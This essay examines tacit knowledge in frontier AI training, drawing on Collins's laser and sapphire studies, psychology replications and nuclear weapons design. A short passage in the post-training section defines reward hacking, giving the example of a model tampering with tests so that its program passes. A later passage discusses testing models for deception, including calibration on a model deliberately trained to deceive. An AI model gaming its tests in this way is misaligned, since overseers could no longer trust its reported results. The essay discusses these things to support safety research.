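# Tacit knowledge in frontier AI development and what it means for outside safety researchers

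## What tacit knowledge is, and the argument that outsiders lack it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot, so documents alone do not pass it on. People can write down explicit knowledge, store it and copy it without ever meeting. Philosophers and sociologists of science use the distinction to explain why one laboratory can fail to repeat another's work even with the published account. The distinction matters for AI because a few companies, the frontier labs, train the most capable models, while many of the people who study the safety of those models work elsewhere and know the training mainly from papers. This raises the question of whether a capable safety researcher who has read every public paper could still misjudge how a company trained a current model.

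The public account of how any one model was trained is short. Anthropic releases each new model with a system card that reports the company's tests of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages, but the section on training data and process takes up only one. Anthropic writes that it used a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models, that it filtered the mix and removed duplicates, and that later training aimed at an assistant with the values in the company's published constitution. A good part of the page concerns the web crawler. The section omits the proportions of the mix, the tasks the model practised on and the way Anthropic graded them, although a later chapter reviews the training data for problems such as lying. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos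 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November, with a new card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that card by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), covers the card's training section under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

So the researcher could easily go wrong. It is harder to say what she is missing. It may be a number that the company keeps private or a skill that its staff could not describe even if they tried, and these are very different gaps.

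### How a company makes a production model

A production model is one that a company trains for customers or for its own daily use, rather than for an experiment. Staff first collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and try to balance topics and sources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers. The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. Each mistake is used to slightly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has a broad command of language and facts but is not yet an assistant.

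Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may reflect which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers also use RL to teach models to reason at length, and the reasoning a model writes out before its answer is called its chain of thought. Models can also learn to get a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model that scores points whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests.

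Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this stage as highly labour-intensive and attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to it, together with extra computation at the time of use. If lab staff develop tacit knowledge anywhere, this stage is a likely place.

An outside safety researcher studies AI safety at a university, a non-profit or a government institute, or independently, rather than as an employee of a frontier lab. Outsiders differ widely in their access to models. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, in-house, but it also engages external evaluators, who may test versions with and without the training that makes the model harmless. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, was among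 the testers. A METR researcher with that kind of access and a doctoral student using a public chatbot are both outsiders, but they lack different things.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, published in the 1960s, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognise a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how.

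Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had already explained such cases by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A cyclist has focal awareness of the ride, which he attends to, and subsidiary awareness of the many small muscular acts he relies on without attending to them. Polanyi held that a person cannot have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once, so a cyclist who fixed his whole attention on the separate movements would no longer be able to ride. An ordinary cyclist knows the movements, since he makes them correctly, but he could not list them.

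Polanyi argued that people can teach one another to cycle and swim without being able to tell everything they know. Instruction, he said, always leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by an intelligent effort of his own, and what he discovers in closing it is what the teacher could not tell him. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but the list is of no use to them until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

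Polanyi went on to claim that all understanding has a tacit part, even the understanding of a plain written sentence. If so, frontier labs trivially hold tacit knowledge, as every workplace does. This matters to outsiders only if people in the labs have tacit knowledge that an able researcher with a similar education lacks. Polanyi's slogan is also ambiguous. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether "cannot tell" means that nobody can tell all of the knowledge at one time, or that nobody can ever tell it. Know-how that is tacit only for now may be published next year.

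### Collins's five kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent most of his career among physicists, made tacit knowledge something one can look for in a laboratory. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) studies a Russian measurement that Western groups took about twenty years to repeat. It defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulas, diagrams or verbal instructions. Collins distinguished five kinds, listed below with invented examples from model training.

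1. *Concealed knowledge* is what one side keeps back, because it does not want to share "the tricks of the trade" or because a journal has no space for them. For illustration: a data team knows what share of computer code in the pre-training mix works best, and the company removes the figure from the paper.
2. *Mismatched salience* arises because a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and the two sides attend to different ones. For illustration: an outsider trying to copy an RL method asks about the size of the weight updates. The lab's engineers answer fully. It never occurs to them to mention that they throw out every task the model already solves each time, since they assume that everyone does.
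3. *Ostensive knowledge* is what a person can grasp by having someone point at the thing, and not from words or pictures. For illustration: an engineer sits beside a newcomer in front of a live chart of a training run and points out which jolts in the curve are harmless and which mean that someone should stop the run. "Spiky" describes both.
4. *Unrecognised knowledge* consists of habits that matter although nobody has noticed that they do. For illustration: a team always begins RL from a model that has first seen a certain set of worked examples. The examples happen to keep its chain of thought readable. New staff inherit the start-up script and the benefit with it.
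5. *Uncognised knowledge* is an ability that people have without knowing how they do it, as native speakers form acceptable sentences. For illustration: a senior researcher glances at a result, feels that it is too good, and sends a colleague to look for a bug, with no reason that she could write down.

Collins thought the concealed kind philosophically dull, because only a decision or a page limit keeps it out of print. Unrecognised knowledge often becomes explicit as a field comes to understand itself better. He left open whether science could one day completely explain the abilities that make up the last kind. In the sapphire case, he found that none of this last kind passed between the two groups, because both already shared the broad language of their science. The same may be true of a frontier lab and the university departments from which it recruits.

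Thornton doubts that the unrecognised kind counts as knowledge. People who copy a working design, including a feature whose importance they have missed, seem to him to benefit from copying without knowing anything about the feature. This is a fair objection to the word "knowledge", but it matters less to an outsider, who lacks the habit whatever it is called.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

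In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it hasn't been written down. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is held by a society, like the rules of a language, and people pick it up by living in that society. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes both somatic knowledge, to balance, and collective knowledge, to understand what other road users expect.

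Secrets and mismatched salience are both forms of relational tacit knowledge, which Collins described as "tacit for no deep reason" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book. He thought that people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit too, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do this for collective knowledge. In one of his examples, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins also observed that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person learning them. A researcher who returns from three months at a lab convinced that one has to be there may therefore be right that she learned something, but unable to tell whether she could have learned it from an email.

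Critics have challenged both the relational and the collective categories in the scheme. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, argues that relational knowledge does not belong in it, because when one person knows something and has not told another, the first has explicit knowledge, the second is simply ignorant, and neither has tacit knowledge. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a social account of how people understand one another is explanation enough, without positing knowledge that belongs to a collective. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, finds the relational kind worth studying precisely because it blurs the line between tacit and explicit.

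Taber's complaint matters in practice here. A company could write down its concealed knowledge but chooses to withhold it, and calling that knowledge tacit makes the choice look unavoidable. Mismatched salience is harder to classify, because the expert has never put the missing knowledge into words and does not realise that anyone needs it.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans say that building and handling equipment draws on somatic knowledge, while judging how skilled and trustworthy other scientists are draws on collective knowledge. People train models from a keyboard, so somatic knowledge, or bodily skill, probably matters little. The kinds that could matter are relational knowledge, which the labs could share with some effort, and a collective sense of which results to believe and which model is good enough to release.

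### Secrets, unpublished findings and missing access

An outsider may not know a lab's methods for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge, the most visible being trade secrets. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), which examines methods for tracing a model's outputs back to its training examples, reports that no leading lab made the training datasets of its frontier models public, partly because the data belong to its "secret sauce". A dataset is a set of files that can be handed over without an apprenticeship, so the remedy is disclosure, whether voluntary or required by law.

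Disclosures can contain little detail. Under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI, another frontier lab, published a seven-page form about the data behind its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text, the highest band on the form. It names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and three earlier OpenAI models that generated artificial data. It doesn't give the proportions of the data or the order in which it was used in training. A stricter form would help fill these gaps. Sending more researchers to visit would help little, if at all, because a visitor who signs a confidentiality agreement may learn the missing details but be unable to use them in public work.

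Some findings stay unpublished even though nobody is keeping them secret. For example, an experiment gives a negative result, and the team moves on to the next model before anyone writes it up. Staff need time and a reason to write, and a company could clear much of the backlog by giving them a few days for short research notes.

A researcher may also know exactly what to do but lack the means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. An outsider in this position needs computing power or access to a model, either an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or a closed one through special access. Talking to lab staff doesn't provide these resources. Lacking them may also keep an outsider from gaining tacit knowledge. If Polanyi was right that a pupil can learn the last part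 of a skill only through practice, then someone who can never run a large training job will never acquire the feel for it, however well the staff explain it.

The direct way to share knowledge that really is tacit is to work together, through visits, joint projects, secondments or hiring. Collins pointed out that difficult procedures also become routine in other ways. People in a field learn to explain what they could previously only do, or someone builds the skill into a device that others can use without learning it. This packaging, called black-boxing, is familiar in software, where a free program can contain years of other people's trial and error.

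A thought experiment can separate the four obstacles. Suppose a lab gave an outsider all its internal documents, had its staff write up every finding, and supplied as many chips as she asked for. Anything she still could not do until she had spent some weeks beside people who can do it would depend on tacit knowledge.

### The four-step argument

The case for working in or near the frontier labs rests on four claims:

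1. The labs hold know-how that is not public.
2. Some of this know-how bears on safety.
3. It passes only through personal contact.
4. Outsiders cannot rebuild it in time.

If all four claims are true, safety researchers who rely on papers, open-weight models and public products will fall behind, and those who can should move closer. But this conclusion follows only if all four are true of the same piece of know-how, and it is easy to support each with a different example. The mixture of pre-training data is certainly unpublished and may well affect safety, but a spreadsheet could convey it. An engineer's ability to spot a failing training run may pass only from person to person and have little to do with whether the finished model deceives anyone.

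There is little dispute about the first claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least about the models that companies use only internally. This does not show that the missing know-how is tacit. If a lab team struggled to repeat its colleagues' work from full internal notes, that would be evidence that it is. If outside groups matched a lab's result on the first attempt from the paper alone, that would be evidence against it.

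Whether this know-how bears on safety depends on what makes a model safe. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment (how closely its behaviour follows what its developers intend) to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during RL. That ties safety to the parts of training that the public documents describe in least detail. Stronger evidence that the know-how matters for safety would be a case in which outsiders drew a wrong conclusion about a production model because they did not know how its developer had trained it. The claim would be weaker if labs checked outsiders' safety findings on their own models and the findings held up.

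The third claim is the boldest, because of the word "only". If a group has the documents, equipment and money but keeps failing until soon after a visit, that would be good evidence for the claim. Success from documents, code or correspondence alone would be evidence against it. Even where conversation is enough, it may work less well at a distance. In a 2021 *Q&A* in Physics Today, Collins argued that scientists build trust in small face-to-face groups and that video meetings work mainly among people who already know each other, though he said his surveys were small. A safety researcher may also need less than the full skill. Long conversation with practitioners can give an outsider interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field as practitioners do without doing the work oneself.

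AI may be weakening this argument. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that language models can infer from experts' behaviour what the experts have trouble articulating, and explain it in ways that help novices. The same technique, applied to a training team's records, might turn some of the team's tacit knowledge into text. But the company would own that text, so outsiders would still lack the knowledge because it was secret, even though it was no longer tacit.

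The fourth claim depends on what "in time" means. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks after the date on its system card for Fable 5.1. At that pace, an outsider who needs a year to work out how a lab trained a model will be describing one that the lab has since replaced several times. This supports the claim if each new model brings new methods and faults, but if the faults carry over, a year may be soon enough. The useful evidence is therefore how long outside groups have taken to rebuild a method after a lab first showed that it worked, and whether what they learned was still true of the models in use by then.

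## Building a laser and measuring sapphire from published papers

The best-known evidence that know-how travels with people comes from Harry Collins's study of a laser. Around 1970, Collins was a master's student at the University of Essex looking for a laboratory to write about. He found physicists who were trying to copy a new laser from Canada, and decided to trace how they and other groups learned to build it. Almost thirty years later, he watched physicists in Glasgow repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire that Western laboratories had failed to reproduce for two decades. The two cases show what scientists left out of print, how the missing parts reached other people and how long that took. Neither case involves AI safety, so neither can show that unpublished know-how matters for it.

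### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. An electrical discharge has to pump energy evenly through the gas, but above very low pressures the current tends to collapse into an arc. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got beyond about half an atmosphere. Its builders sent the current across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable, and used pulses too short for an arc to form. They called it the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) gave the laboratory the pseudonym Origin. Its staff had first run the device early in 1968 and had a better version by that autumn, but both stayed classified for two years.

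The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would own, so lack of money explains little of the trouble other laboratories had. Someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. The later "double discharge" version, in which a preliminary discharge prepares the gas for the main pulse, might take several weeks because its parts could need complex machining.

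In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the announcement, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Five were university departments, one was a defence laboratory that he called Grimbledon, and one belonged to another branch of government. He found them by asking at each laboratory who else was working on the laser. That method can miss a group that nobody else has heard of, and such a group might have built the laser from the literature alone. So Collins also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. He found no other laboratories. He interviewed people at all seven, toured their laboratories, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

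Collins told Jomisko (2013), in *Harry's Code*, that the infrared beam of a working TEA laser could make a lump of concrete smoke, so it was easy to tell who had succeeded. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that copied the laser had learned from one that already had it working, through visits, phone calls or staff transfers. Four of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins mapped were long-term moves, such as visiting fellowships and student placements. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

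Collins later called this "a very clean result" in an interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), recalling that everyone with a working laser had spent time in the company of others who had one. The result in the 1974 paper is a little less clean. Telephone calls count as contact in that paper, and attempts that followed a visit often failed, so the builders had to go back or ring again. Contact seems to have been necessary within this group of laboratories but far from sufficient, and it did not always mean spending months with someone.

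The written sources were also poor. A journal rejected Origin's first article because a referee found it not particularly interesting, and most British scientists learned of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. The first full journal article, published in June 1970, gave too little detail to build a laser from. Some of Collins's interviewees thought the early articles would have misled them more than helped them. A member of Origin told him that an article always gives enough to prove that you have done the work but never enough for anyone else to do it. In 2021, however, Collins told *Physics Today* that there had been "very good information in the journals". If his earlier, harsher judgement is right, the failures are good evidence for the first step of the argument about outsiders, that laboratories held back know-how. They are weaker evidence for the third step, that such know-how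 passes only through personal contact, because nobody had yet tried to write a full account.

### Leads, electrodes and banister rail

Some of what was missing could not have gone into a paper in 1970, because the builders did not know that it mattered. One example is the length of the lead, the wire that joined the capacitor to the top electrode. The laser needs a very fast pulse of current. A voltage V across an inductance L makes the current rise at a rate of V/L, so a longer lead, which has more inductance, slows the pulse. Circuit diagrams do not show how long a lead should be. As Collins described it, someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. The result looked like a laser but did not fire. Someone who had visited a working laser would have seen an awkward metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode,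 and would have built one too.

People who copied the frame did not necessarily know why it worked, and these are the copyists Thornton meant. Once somebody had noticed the effect, the missing instruction, "keep the top lead short", would have fitted in any methods section. The 1974 paper describes a similar case. A scientist at Origin realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which builders at the time thought quite unimportant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience.

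The electrodes caused the opposite problem. For one double discharge design, the laboratory that supplied the know-how gave out equations for the curved surfaces, known as Rogowski profiles, and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had cut them roughly from templates and finished them with a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that better cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Contact with an expert had passed on a false belief about how exact the machining had to be, which laboratories that already knew otherwise could have corrected.

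Even the experts understood the double discharge laser poorly. One of its developers told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. A British group that started too late to be included in Collins's sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to fire, and gave up without knowing why. Another researcher said that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because they worked perhaps one day in five. At that stage, laboratories could not have provided a complete recipe even if they had shared everything they knew.

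### Answering without volunteering

Most of the help within Britain came from Grimbledon. The other six laboratories made fifteen pairs, and in eight of these neither laboratory had heard of the other's work on the laser. When Collins told them the names of the others, nobody got in touch. He also told one laboratory about useful progress at another, but this had no effect either.

No laboratory admitted to keeping secrets. Nearly everyone told Collins that visitors were welcome at any time, and nobody reported a flat refusal. But hosts sometimes showed only part of the apparatus, or answered every question truthfully and volunteered nothing. Visitors who did not know that a part mattered would not ask about it, so the host could keep the secret and still appear open. One scientist said that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins got people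 to admit to this only after detailed technical probing, which he could do because he had by then learned a lot about the laser and did not compete with them.

A host who answers questions but volunteers nothing exploits mismatched salience, which Collins later listed among his five kinds of tacit knowledge. The visitor cannot tell whether the host left something out because he thought it obvious or because he wanted to keep it secret. Anyone who studies an AI company by asking its staff questions faces the same limit, including METR with its questionnaires.

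Collins put the reticence down mainly to competition. Small university groups feared that larger ones would pick up their ideas and get ahead of them. Grimbledon shared freely because it was well in front and had nothing to fear from British universities. But the laboratory became harder to approach as enquiries piled up. One of the laser's inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and demands for his appearance stopped his development work for that whole year. Even a frontier lab that was willing to help would lose staff time in this way if know-how had to pass from person to person.

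The laser soon became easier to get. Two Canadian firms bought patent rights and began to manufacture it, and one British laboratory bought a finished laser after failing to build its own, a simple case of black-boxing. A later article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* gave scale drawings, photographs, the manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it. Its staff first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct, then decided to make the electrodes out of graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would end, so he had no fair test of whether a laser could be built from a very full description.

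He also allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser, although apparently neither had thought of the simpler design. This counts against the fourth step of the argument, that outsiders cannot rebuild know-how in time, because a capable group already working on the same problem did not need long.

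### Twenty years to measure sapphire

A vibrating sapphire crystal rings like a bell, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Q is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost per cycle. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, the ringing falls to about 37 per cent of its original amplitude in Q/(πf) seconds. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values as high as 400 million. With that Q, a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second would take about 53 minutes to fall to 37 per cent. Physicists wanted a material with such a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia measured much lower values.

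To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread, clamps the thread's two ends above it and pumps out the air. The experimenter then sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to track how the ringing decays. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes Q look lower than it is.

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov came back in June 1999 with another crystal, and after another week of work the group measured a Q of more than 100 million, the first measurement that high in the West. They got a similar result from sapphire grown in America, which ended the suspicion that the Russians just had special crystals. A Glasgow physicist who had worked beside Checkhov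 then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow physicists said they had mainly learned patience. They used to make several runs in a morning and accept the figure if it kept coming out the same. Checkhov would spend days changing one thing after another by tiny amounts before he believed such a figure. He also fitted in more runs by halving the two and a half hours that Glasgow had spent pumping out air before each measurement, since a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything except the final run. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy, and he used fine Chinese silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire.

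The thread also needed the right amount of grease. With too little it stuck and slipped against the crystal, and with too much the crystal wobbled. One of Checkhov's methods was to use lard, and another was to draw the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin, so their notebook recorded whose grease was on which thread. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) told the story as if this human grease had solved the mystery. In Collins's account, the two methods were interchangeable, and grease was one of many things that had to be right.

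Several of these points were already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film where the thread touched the crystal, and gave pork fat as an example. It also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a rough diagram. Published work had not conveyed how much each detail mattered or how long to keep trying. Collins proposed a partial remedy that takes little effort, which is that authors should report how many attempts their first success took and how many they still need to succeed. A paper on a training method could likewise include the number of runs that failed before one worked.

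The visits also built trust, which began to matter well before anyone succeeded. After a few days in Moscow the Glasgow physicists believed the Russian result, although they had never seen a high Q measured. The care the Russians took impressed them, as did the way Checkhov's predictions about the Glasgow apparatus later kept coming true. Checkhov had left them a piece of Russian sapphire, and they spent three weeks testing it with twenty different suspensions but measured only a poor Q. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that such an exchange would almost count as disproof of a paranormal claim. The Glasgow group still believed the result and carried on, and they turned out to be right, but the same trust would have kept them working just as hard if the Russians had been mistaken.

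The sapphire case is good evidence that visits can succeed where papers have failed, but not that visits are the only way. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, with tungsten wire, and an American group had measured high values in glass by a different method. The twenty-year delay is a poor guide to how long outsiders need, since Collins attributed only part of it to missing tacit knowledge. The Cold War kept the two sides apart for much of that time. Once they began to visit each other, success took about a year.

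### The experimenter's regress

In 1972 Collins drove 7,000 miles around North America to finish the laser study and compare it with more disputed fields, including the search for gravitational waves. Driving home across Nevada, he saw that the comparison would not work. He could tell a working laser by its beam, but physicists disagreed about whether a good gravitational-wave detector of that period ought to detect anything, so he couldn't say which groups had learned to build one. He thought he had wasted his grant. Some twenty minutes later, as he recalls in Fetz and Collins, he realised that the physicists could not tell either, and that this was more interesting than what he had set out to find.

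Collins had noticed that testing a detector can be circular. To find out whether a signal exists, scientists need a good detector, and they judge whether a detector is good by checking that it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether the signal exists, which is what they wanted to find out. In *The Seven Sexes*, Collins (1975) concluded that a scientist whose result others fail to replicate can always reply that the others did the experiment badly. He later named this circle the experimenter's regress. In his view, scientists get out of it by agreeing on who is competent, and more experiments alone cannot settle the matter.

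Physicists can also check an instrument by calibrating it, which means feeding the detector a signal of known strength and seeing whether it responds. In *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Perovic (2017) describes Allan Franklin's reply to Collins, that calibration can support a result independently of how anyone interprets it. Calibration narrows the dispute a good deal, though critics can still object that the artificial signal differs from the real one. Pinch, a former collaborator, reviews Collins's work in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* and finds a tension between Collins's account of tacit knowledge and the regress. The account takes it as a fact that some people can do a thing and others cannot, while the regress makes success depend on what people agree to call success.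 The laser study depended on the smoking concrete as a test of success, and Collins had no equivalent in the disputed fields.

Sapphire falls somewhere in between. A high Q produces no visible sign of success like a laser's beam, but most mistakes let energy escape and lower the measured Q, and few raise it. A high reading is therefore good evidence of skill, while a low one may mean a poor crystal or a poor experimenter.

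Some work on AI resembles the laser. An outside group that copies a method for training a model to solve mathematics problems can count how many the model solves. Tests for bad behaviour can be much more like the detector. Suppose an outsider tests a production model for deception and finds none. The model may be honest, or the test may be too weak to detect deception. If she does find deception and the company replies that she ran the test badly, she has no evidence as plain as a hole burned in the wall. She could use Franklin's remedy and calibrate the test on a model she had deliberately trained to deceive. But a company could object that planted deception looks different from deception that arises in ordinary training.

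Without a clear signal of success or failure, a lack of know-how is also harder to notice. The laser builders knew they had failed, so they telephoned for help. A safety researcher who has overlooked an equivalent of the short lead may get a plausible result, publish it and never learn that anything was wrong. In this respect, the laser study probably makes the outsider's position look better than it is.

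### Repeating experiments in psychology

Collins studied a handful of groups working on one device and did not claim that they were typical. He thought the field suited his point unusually well because it was so new that the scientists had learned little of the relevant skill during their training, and because experimental skill is easier to see than theoretical skill. In an older field, a newcomer might have learned most of the tacit knowledge at university.

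Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, report a recent test from a very different science. They followed sixteen projects, most of them in psychology, that had won Dutch grants to repeat well-known studies. They interviewed the project leaders and about twenty other researchers, and observed the work in six experiments. Many of the researchers had expected the published procedure to be enough, but found that it was not. One said her team could not have repeated the original analysis without talking to the authors, even though she thought the paper was very good. The newer protocols, written for replication, also needed explaining. A laboratory manager on several large projects said he settled his questions by writing to the authors or by video call.

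Those gaps were mostly details that somebody could explain from a distance, but other parts of the work took practice. An assistant who had to put participants under stress learned to be "strict and cold" by copying her supervisor, who liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants first so that they knew how it felt. Another researcher preferred to run the eye-tracking sessions herself because the equipment was sensitive and students sometimes handled it badly. Psychologists in 2025 still relied on contact, as the laser builders had, but a conversation was enough for much of what they needed.

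The psychologists had no test of success as clear as smoking concrete, and they knew that people could blame a failed replication on how they had done it. Many therefore registered their criteria for success in advance, often after asking the original authors to approve the plan. In one project, the original study had reported that 98 per cent of participants behaved as predicted. The team debated whether 75 or 50 per cent would be enough to confirm it, and chose 75, partly because reviewers might think 50 too lenient. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues found that registration moved most of the arguing to before the data came in, but did not end it. In a study run across several laboratories, the registered criteria implied that the result had held up in most of them and failed in the rest. Some of the team then decided that the criteria had been too strict and that every laboratory had reproduced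 the effect, while a colleague insisted on keeping to the registered criteria. They all accepted the data but argued for a long time about how to word the paper.

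## Copying nuclear weapons from documents

Governments tried to copy a device from a full description long before the laser builders did, and on a far larger scale. In 1945 the Soviet Union set out to copy the American atomic bomb from a spy's description. Two years later Britain began its own copy, with the help of scientists who had worked on the original. Success is easier to judge with these bombs than in the psychology experiments, because people seldom disagree about whether a nuclear test worked.

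MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world might lose the ability to make such weapons. Most people assume it could not, because the physics is widely published, but the physics might not be enough. If designers also depend on tacit knowledge, and nobody designs or builds a weapon for about two generations, the people who have that knowledge will die without passing it on. Their successors could still make weapons, but they would have to reinvent them, even with the old diagrams. The evidence comes from the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the time that later programmes took.

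### Planning for 43 people and employing 3,000

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, opened in 1943 to design the first atomic bomb. Physicists already understood the principle, and Robert Serber summarized what was known for new recruits in just five lectures. Many physicists expected the rest to be easy. Eugene Wigner warned his friend Edward Teller against joining, because he thought the only hard part was producing the uranium or plutonium, which other sites would do. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

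Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but most came from practical work that had looked simple in advance. For example, the physicists had thought they could buy one main component from the Army or the Navy, but neither made anything suitable, so Los Alamos designed and tested most of it. The laboratory began much like a large university physics department and became an organisation of specialists with narrow tasks. On one problem outside nuclear physics, its very talented team made slow progress because its work was "too formal and mathematical". Most of the simple physical intuitions the team needed reportedly came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with long experience of how fluids behave.

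All this shows that the physicists' explicit knowledge was not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the other knowledge they needed was tacit. As MacKenzie and Spinardi concede, some of it may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, which the physicists had never studied. The worst setback, which forced the laboratory to abandon a design in July 1944, came from a property of plutonium that nobody had yet measured but that could easily be written down once someone had. Likewise, outsiders can infer little from the large staff of a frontier lab about how much of the staff's knowledge is tacit.

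### Ten years to train a designer

By the 1980s, American designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines to simulate how a weapon would behave. The people who used these programs did not think they contained most of what the laboratories knew. The programs relied on approximations, and staff adjusted them to fit the results of earlier test explosions. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it.

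Nuclear weapon designers relied on what they called judgment, a feel for what would work and for which parts of a computer program they could trust. A recruit with a background in the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Younger designers learned by working beside senior ones, who checked their simulation results. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another said he had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because "it's too dynamic."

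His reason has the same ambiguity that Thornton found in Polanyi's slogan. He may have meant that words could never capture the judgment, or that the work kept changing faster than he could describe it. If he meant the second, short notes that somebody kept up to date might have worked even though a textbook didn't.

Factory production also required judgment. "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication," said one source quoted by the two sociologists, and production workers learned to fill the gaps in their instructions. When a part arrived with a small scratch, the factory sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the scratch mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at one laboratory handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. A weapon built later to the same drawings could still differ from the first because suppliers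 had closed or materials had changed, and someone had to decide whether the difference was important.

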